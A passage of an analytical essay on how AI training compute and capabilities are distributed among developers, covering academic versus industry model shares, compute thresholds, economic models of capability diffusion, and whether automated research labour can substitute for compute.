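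The gap between institutions widened in the years when the free tools became good, so the tools were not enough to close it. They may still have slowed the widening, since the gap could easily have grown more if every university had needed its own version of Krizhevsky's code.

New research tools have sometimes narrowed the gap between universities. Ahmed and Wahed cite earlier work finding that Bitnet, a computer network that preceded the modern internet, helped middle-ranking universities more than elite ones. Bitnet made collaboration easier, and middle-ranking departments already had most of the other resources they needed. Departments with PyTorch, by contrast, still lacked the necessary GPUs.

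### Who trains the large models

The divide between academia and industry is sharper among models than among conference papers, which include plenty of theory and small experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 650 notable machine-learning models and looked at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams made 81%. The researchers left out models that were notable only for being widely used, since that criterion would have favoured companies with many customers.

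Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest model that an academically led team had trained with self-supervised learning (on unlabelled data, as language models are) was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its training used supercomputers at a US national laboratory but took less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model.

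Money is only part of Besiroglu and colleagues' explanation. A large cluster also needs dedicated engineers, whereas doctoral students in machine learning mostly work alone or in small groups. Research agents might reduce this shortage of engineers more directly than any other barrier in these studies. Some of the shift was also a matter of taste, because academics may find new problems more interesting than further increases in scale.

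Many researchers who could not afford to train large models turned to ones that companies had released. The number of papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, that studied Google's language model BERT and related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Releasing these models widened access by letting researchers do serious work without training a model themselves, but they depended on Google's decision to publish BERT.

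The more recent *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them (92%), universities alone made one, and companies and universities together made five. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11, and these three made 44% of the total.

The count of one academic model is probably too low. The figures come from a database whose models Epoch AI selects by hand. A small model may need to gather citations or users before it qualifies, while a very expensive one usually qualifies at once. Stanford HAI copied the data in February 2026, too early for many academic models from 2025 to have been noticed. But this delay can't explain the fall that Besiroglu and colleagues found, because they compared only models that used a lot of compute.

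The same survey counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Many of these must be coursework or abandoned experiments, but even a small fraction would mean a large number of people building with AI. The project count and the count of 95 models measure different kinds of access. Someone with a GitHub project may be training a useful model or just calling someone else's.

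Free software also covers less of the work of training frontier models than it used to. In 2020, developers of notable models published their training code about as often as they withheld it. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open source for only four. PyTorch is still free, but companies mostly keep private the code they write on top of it to train frontier models.

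### Counting models above a fixed line

"Notable" is a loose standard, so some researchers count models by training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that might pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's list of models that probably passed this threshold runs to mid-2025 and includes 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI had made eight, Google six, Anthropic five, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, one.

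Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI calls that figure speculative.

Far fewer models come close to the largest training run, Grok-3, than exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Only six have an estimated training compute of at least a tenth of Grok-3's, and they come from five developers: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Meta was still training its model, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI made the estimate. Google's is an older model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The list has no figures for Google's newest models, so the true number was probably higher than six.

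These figures are approximate. Epoch AI estimated the compute of many models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Another 22 models may or may not belong on the list.

The number of developers above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly while the number near the top hardly changes, even if developers remain just as unequal. For example, suppose there are twenty developers, each able to afford half as much compute as the one above it, and the threshold is the size of the largest run in year 0. If everyone's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs, more developers pass the threshold over time, but each stays the same proportion behind the largest.

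| Year | Largest run, as a multiple of the line | Developers at or above the line | Developers with at least a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 97 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 448 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 2,060 | 12 | 4 |

After five years, twelve developers can do what only one could do at the start, but no developer has gained on any other. The twelfth still has about a two-thousandth of the leader's compute, so that column alone does not show that the field has opened up.

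Developers must also keep scaling up quickly to stay at the frontier. At 4.6-fold annual growth, a training run that matches the world's largest today will be less than a tenth the size of the largest in about eighteen months.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then places other models below that run in roughly the proportions seen since 2010 and counts how many exceed a given threshold. In the middle scenario, the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. The low and high scenarios give 61 and 528 for 2030.

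Historically, a median of three models a year have been within a factor of ten of the largest training run. In the middle scenario, there are eleven such models in 2030.

The figure of three is more reliable than the figure of eleven because it was observed. Epoch AI assumed eleven as an input to its projection, by extending a historical trend that it describes as weak. Its high scenario assumes 56, which would make the frontier far more open. The projection is therefore good evidence that the number above a fixed threshold will soon be large, but much weaker evidence about the number near the frontier.

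The projection also counts models rather than developers, and one company can release several models in a year. If each developer near the frontier released two, eleven models would come from five or six developers. A list that ends in mid-2025, with two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, is too old to show whether the projection is on track.

Costs are falling for developers who train at a fixed scale and rising for those at the frontier. Epoch AI expects computing performance per dollar to improve about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the cost of a fixed-size training run to roughly a quarter after five years. The purchase price of the hardware behind the largest run has been growing about threefold a year. Five years at that rate would multiply the price by 243 and bring the largest cluster to about $200 billion by 2030. The threefold rate is higher than the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues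 found, at least partly because they counted only the wear on the chips during a run and averaged over the leading models.

A fixed amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the slowest rate, matching a model three years later takes about a sixth of the original compute, and at the fastest, less than a hundredth. The number of actors who can reach GPT-4's level is therefore growing faster than any count based on FLOP, though the range of estimates makes it very uncertain how much faster.

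### Compute at the leading developers

A developer's total computing power is a better guide to what it could train next than its latest training run, because most research compute goes on experiments. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of total computing power for five leading developers, based on the developers' disclosures about electricity use, on financial filings and on its own study of data centres. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

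| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

With a million of these, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The five organisations together were using about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million, so the five were using about a third of it, if the two estimates refer to about the same date.

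The ranking in the table is uncertain. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely, and those for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. The figures also include compute used to serve users, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, so a company with fewer customers could have more left for training than its rank suggests. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out Chinese developers, including Alibaba, which released nearly as many notable models in 2025 as Google.

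OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed the power capacity of its computers over several years. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, and that its compute grew about 17-fold in two years. SpaceXAI had considerably more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, but was probably still fifth.

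OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of this again goes to research and training, a rival spending a tenth as much on them would need $2.5 billion a year. That is more than eleven times what Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose accounts are public, spent on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025.

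## Economic models of how capability spreads

Economic models explain how one improvement in efficiency can take many more developers past a fixed threshold without bringing them closer to the frontier. They also help explain how a new tool changes the gap between large and small developers, which counts of developers do not measure.

### Who gets there first

The model by Pilz and colleagues has two steps. Hardware turns dollars into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

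performance = A(H(investment))

H is the hardware available at the time, and A is the algorithms. Together they make up what the paper calls compute efficiency. Performance is measured directly, for example as a model's loss on test data. A capability is something the model can do in practice, such as fixing a bug, and it may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

Better chips or algorithms raise performance at every budget (the performance effect) and lower the budget needed for a given performance (the access effect).

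The cost of training an ImageNet classifier fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, an example of the access effect. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that every nine months better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same accuracy. Over four years, this gives a 4-fold saving from hardware and a 40-fold saving from algorithms. Together they give a saving of about 160-fold, close to the actual fall, so most of the saving probably came from algorithms.

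At these rates, the cost of a fixed result halves roughly every six and a half months. Suppose a new capability costs $200 million to train today, and three actors have budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. The richest can afford it after six and a half months, the next after 28 months and the poorest after 50. By then the richest actor can buy a hundred times the effective compute the capability needs, and has probably found several newer capabilities that nobody else can train.

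In this example, an actor with a tenth of the budget reaches the same capability 22 months later. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the delay between the first developer and the rest a critical period, because governments can use it to prepare for the spread of a dangerous capability. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for everyone, the delay would shrink to about 13 months, but the smaller actor would still have a tenth of the larger one's effective compute. A shorter delay is therefore weak evidence that small developers are catching up with large ones, because faster progress shortens it even when their relative positions stay the same.

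Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax each one.

Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for a current frontier training run and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. An actor that keeps spending $10 million falls further behind with each generation, although its models keep improving.

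Developers also don't all get the same improvements. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues also raise a possibility that research agents have since made a central issue: if models become good enough at research, the leaders could run more and better automated researchers than anyone else and so improve their efficiency faster.

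Without the third assumption, smaller actors are better off, at least as users. They can pay for access to a leader's model, or download an open-weight one and build on it, as researchers did with BERT.

The lead can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better digit reader. Pilz and colleagues do not estimate how close general-purpose models are to any such ceiling, and their curves of performance against investment are only illustrations.

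### Three developers and one new tool

A tool's effect on the gap between developers depends on who gains most from it. Suppose three developers have 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP for training, and that a fixed capability level requires 10²⁵ effective FLOP. Effective FLOP are the number of operations needed to get the same result with the old tools. At first, only the middle and large developers can reach that level.

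If a new tool makes everyone 10 times as efficient, all three can. A free compiler that speeds up every training run might work like this.

A tool can also give a larger gain to developers with more compute. Suppose the gain is again 10-fold for the small developer but 17.8-fold for the middle one and 31.6-fold for the large one, rising with the fourth root of compute. Research agents might have this effect if their best ideas only help large models, or if they need a lot of compute for experiments to find any good ideas.

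Finally, the two smaller developers might gain 10-fold by imitating a method the leader already uses, while the leader gains nothing. They could learn the method from a paper, hire someone who knows it, have an agent reconstruct it from public hints, or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

| Who gains | Effective FLOP: small | Middle | Large | Developers at the fixed level | Large ÷ small | Developers with at least a tenth of the leader's effective FLOP |
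|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Everyone equally | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Large developers most | 10²⁵ | 1.78 × 10²⁶ | 3.16 × 10²⁷ | 3 | 316 | 1 |
| Only the imitators | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The number of developers at the fixed level rises from two to three no matter who gains. But the number with at least a tenth of the leader's effective compute stays at two, falls to one or rises to three, depending on who gains.

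Imitation looks like the best case for small developers, but it helps them only until nothing is left to copy. In the example, the middle developer catches up with the leader and then has to find its own improvements. The leader can also keep buying chips. If its compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest training runs, and the others' compute stays the same, the ratio between the large and small developers returns to 100 after about 18 months.

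The same tool can widen the set of actors who can train frontier models in one way and narrow it in another. An agent that writes reliable training code may be most valuable to developers without good engineers, but when it runs experiments it may favour those with the most chips. Which effect is larger depends partly on how easily research labour can replace compute.

### Why the gap in performance might close anyway

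The table compares amounts of compute, but a model's performance grows more slowly than the compute used to train it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that these diminishing returns to scale will eventually make the performance of "meek" models, which are trained on a small, constant budget, converge with that of expensive ones.

They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a language model's loss from its training compute C:

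loss = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ C^0.155

The loss is the sum of a floor that no amount of compute can lower and a reducible part that shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. Each successive tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

Two developers start with the same budget of $1,000, which the paper treats as a leading budget for 2017. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. The meek developer goes on spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The gap between them is the meek developer's reducible loss minus the leader's. With these figures the formulas give:

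| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 9 | $95 million | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

The gap peaks after about three years and four months. After that, the leader has so little reducible loss left that even enormous spending barely helps, while the meek developer still makes progress on $1,000. By year 12, the leader is spending 4.3 million times as much for an advantage less than a third as large as in year 3.

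The argument holds only if both models learn from the same kind of data and have the same loss floor, and if loss keeps following the formula far beyond the range of the runs used to fit it. The timing depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap keeps growing for about ten years.

Most importantly, the meek developer must benefit from algorithmic progress. If leaders kept all of it secret and the meek developer had only better hardware, the formulas would give a gap of about 0.45 in year 12, over seven times the figure in the table. Free tools, and agents that can rediscover a secret method, therefore matter more to this argument than the size of the leader's budget. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap would change very little even if investment stopped growing after five years.

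They call their data on real models inconclusive. The gap between the best models available and the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a model that is cheap to use was not necessarily cheap to train, since large companies also sell small models. When they instead held the number of parameters constant, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing.

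### What a small gap is worth

A loss gap of 0.061 can hide a meaningful difference in ability, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of most text, so a model that learns to do it properly may improve its average loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem, and calculate how much human-written text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the gap in year 3 would take about 13 tokens to detect and the gap in year 12 about 44. A person would need far more, but the models would still be easy to tell apart in principle.

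They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data. These models do more than imitate a fixed body of human text, so the floor in the scaling law may not limit what they can do.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, limits the original claim considerably. It proves that whether performance converges depends on how one measures it. If a measure has an upper limit, as a score out of 100 does, and never falls as compute grows, the gap between the meek developer and the leader eventually disappears. If the measure has no upper limit but grows smoothly, the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute.

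The double logarithm arises because both developers' compute grows exponentially. In the example above, the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by about 1.37 a year for the meek developer and 2.64 for the leader, so the ratio between the two logarithms approaches 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference of 0.66, so a measure that grows exactly like log(log C) would leave a permanent gap of that size. Very few unbounded measures grow more slowly than this.

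Long tasks show how much the choice matters. Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and the leader fails at 0.1% of steps and the meek model at 1%. The leader then completes a ten-step task 99.0% of the time, and the meek model 90.4%. The longest task the leader can complete half the time has about 690 steps, compared with 69 for the meek model.

If both models improve, the leader to an error rate of 0.001% and the meek model to 0.05%, the leader's advantage on the ten-step task falls from 8.6 percentage points to 0.5. But the leader can now handle tasks of about 69,000 steps, while the meek model manages about 1,400. A customer with ten-step tasks would see the gap between the models shrink, while one with very long tasks would see it grow.

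Fogelson and colleagues do something similar with the evaluator METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run trend in METR's original study, and that a developer with GPT-4's budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start at about 6 minutes in March 2023. Their formulas give the leader a horizon of around 11 hours after four years and 400 hours after seven, compared with 1.3 and 9.5 hours for the other developer. On one-hour tasks, however, the leader's advantage in success rate shrinks from 33 percentage points in year four to 12 in year seven. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the exact figures depend heavily on the assumed trend.

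Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer can help only against other computers. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep an advantage in contests between models, such as securities trading, where a slightly better model may earn most of the profit.

Both sides expect a fixed capability level to become affordable to more developers over time, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The effect on who can train frontier models depends on whether extra performance remains useful. It probably does in automated AI research, at least for now, because an agent that can complete longer experiments without help can take on research that a weaker agent can't.

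### Do better algorithms favour large developers?

Both models treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for every budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without various innovations. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

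Most of the individual changes tested, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising values inside the network, saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for untested innovations still accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

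They then compared two architectures, the LSTM and the Transformer, across a range of sizes. The LSTM was a common design for language models before 2017, and nearly all large language models are now based on the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But later refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size they tested.

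Their fitted curves make it possible to check the example in which large developers gain most. With compute C, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern Transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives

equivalent LSTM compute = constant × (Transformer compute)^1.39

The exponent is 0.093 ÷ 0.067, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large, compared with 1.78 times in the example. A 100-fold difference in actual compute is equivalent to a difference of about 600-fold in LSTM compute, so the example, if anything, understates the effect of this innovation.

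The 600-fold figure needs careful interpretation because developers no longer have to compete using LSTMs. A small developer using a Transformer still needs 100 times its present compute to match a rival with 100 times as much. But the same difference in compute now produces a larger relative gap in performance. The small developer's reducible loss is about 1.53 times the large one's with Transformers, whereas it would be about 1.36 times with LSTMs.

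Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs, extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of typical notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide compute between model size and training text, and the switch to Transformers together account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both innovations help more at higher levels of compute, so a developer working at small scale would have seen only a fraction of the gain.

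The estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs have also been tuned much less than Transformers at large scale, so better settings might narrow the difference. The Transformer's growing advantage is therefore more credible than the precise total. The study stops at 2023, so it doesn't show whether later innovations, including those in reinforcement learning, follow the same pattern.

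The effect of automated research on who can train frontier models depends largely on what the agents discover. Agents that tune settings or find small refinements would probably help everyone about equally if the results become public. An agent that discovered an architecture as important as the Transformer could help large developers most, even if it published the discovery the same day. Small developers might not recognise such a discovery, because it could look unremarkable, or worse than existing methods, in the small experiments they can afford.

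### Signs of catching up

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's MMLU-Pro performance into contributions from training compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model.

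Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Efficiency mattered much more at lower levels of performance. The compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

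So the fixed level came to require far less compute while the frontier still required vastly more, much as Pilz and colleagues' model would predict. But the regression can't show whether large developers benefited more from shared progress, because it uses a single multiplier in each period for models of every size. Some of the 8,000-fold fall could also reflect imitation of stronger models rather than greater efficiency, because the study estimates compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used by any stronger model whose outputs it learned from.

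Developers also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. A typical small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Even after allowing for release date, models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Much of the knowledge of how to train efficient models was evidently not available to everyone, so agents might help weaker developers reproduce it.

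In more recent data, lagging developers appear to be catching up. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers as players in a repeated game who invest in skills such as coding and mathematics to win more head-to-head comparisons. They prove that the gaps close if returns diminish for everyone and if a developer that lags in some skill continues to improve at a rate that at least keeps pace with its gap. The second condition nearly assumes the result, so they give a set of circumstances that would meet that condition. One is that a lagging developer still has effective ways to improve, which might not be true if it has run out of compute.

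On LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, the gap in rating between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not just due to the same companies releasing more models. Under the usual rating formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were weakest. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more.

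This looks like the imitation case, but votes are an imperfect measure of the frontier. If two models both answer an everyday question well, the votes won't show that one of them could also work unsupervised for a week. The ratings also don't show how a developer caught up. It may have copied a method, bought more chips or trained on the leader's outputs, and a developer with little compute can do only some of these.

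## Whether research labour can replace compute

A developer short of chips can try to learn more from each experiment by choosing better ideas, catching bugs early, and using small runs to find out what a rich rival learns from large ones. This work takes labour, which AI agents may soon make abundant. A small budget will then go much further than it used to if labour can replace compute, but if research needs the two together, compute will limit progress however much labour is available.

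Most of the evidence comes from a debate among economists and AI researchers about whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that automated research could make AI progress speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends heavily on how well labour replaces compute, so their estimates are useful here too.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the approximate percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the relative price of labour doubles, a laboratory with a σ of 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 uses only 1.4 times as much because compute is a poor replacement for people. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero,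 research needs them in fixed proportions.

The usual formula, here with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

research = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At a σ of exactly 1 it becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose a large developer has 10 units of compute and 10 of labour, and a small one has 1 of each. The large developer does ten times as much research, whatever the value of σ. A free tool then raises each developer's labour to 100 units.

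| σ | Small developer's research | Large developer's research | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 43 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If σ is 2, the tool nearly eliminates the large developer's advantage. If σ is 0.5, the tool only doubles the small developer's research output, and even unlimited labour would not raise that output above 2.

A σ just below 1 allows a much larger speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which is a σ of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That ceiling is high, but it rises in proportion to compute, so a developer with ten times the chips has a ceiling ten times as high.

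### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

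In the version of the model where the constant differs between companies, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers who want to improve a frontier model may have to test ideas at close to its size, and that size keeps growing. The number of these experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by training compute. With this measure, the estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

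Both answers come from the same history, in which the companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If compute is measured per operation, it was getting much cheaper relative to staff, so the growing share spent on it means the companies were substituting compute for staff. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising relative to staff. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on compute because it was getting more expensive, which suggests they probably couldn't do without it.

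The data are too thin to settle which version is right, and the figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, though "training" in the press report may include many runs that never became products. An error in the ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant. But the experiments version uses the ratio as its count of experiments, so the count never changes in their data. They warn in a footnote that that version's estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

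The compute version also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across the checks, which seems generous because σ has crossed 1, the threshold that matters. With only data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites.

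The paper gives one argument against the compute version. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed enormously. The compute version does, however, rely on somewhat better data. The paper does not choose between the versions, and 27 observations are too few to justify a choice.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

The disagreement therefore comes down to how small an experiment can be and still be informative about a large model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) identify the same question in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They call the evidence on compute mixed. From the limited data available, they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute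 as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

Some experiments probably have to be large. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory with only small models could have tested the idea repeatedly and rejected it. But researchers also use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small runs, and some old ideas, including the Transformer, have kept working at much larger scales. Chan and colleagues add that more research could improve the extrapolation.

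Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year. Suppose a useful experiment takes a hundredth of the compute of the final run. If the final run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, each experiment takes 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $22 million at the rental prices used earlier, so a budget of that size covers about ten. If the final run takes 10²⁵ FLOP, each experiment costs about $220,000 and the same budget covers nearly a thousand. A developer with a thousand experiments to choose and interpret has plenty of use for more labour, while one with only ten will mostly be waiting for results.

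If experiments must grow with the final training run, labour can still replace a lot of compute for an actor aiming at a fixed capability level, because the required experiments stop growing. It can replace much less compute at the frontier, which keeps moving.

### Returns to research effort

Even if labour replaces compute well, each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, r. Doubling the total research put into a field multiplies the quality of its software by 2^r, where quality usually means how little compute is needed for a given result. If automated researchers improve the software they run on, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress slows when r is below 1.

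In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates were 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

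Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. With their averages, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

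That calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, as Chan and colleagues say. Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect of limited compute by assuming that σ is 1 and that compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, roughly its share of research spending at OpenAI. If only labour grows, r has to be multiplied by the remaining third, which lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiment compute eventually stops the acceleration no matter how large r is.

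Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their inputs. Counting language-model papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which drew heavily on computer vision. Correcting for this might raise r. Software quality is known only as an average growth rate, and some of that growth may have depended on larger computers introduced at the same time, which would mean the true r is lower. They would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing their discoveries. However, few organisations could test whether ideas work at the frontier, because doing so would take a frontier-sized budget.

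In a METR note (2026), two of its researchers list data, training compute, experiments and the compute used to run AI models as possible limits on an acceleration, but find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. That seems right, since the numbers are compatible with labour replacing a great deal of compute or hardly any.

### What researchers expect

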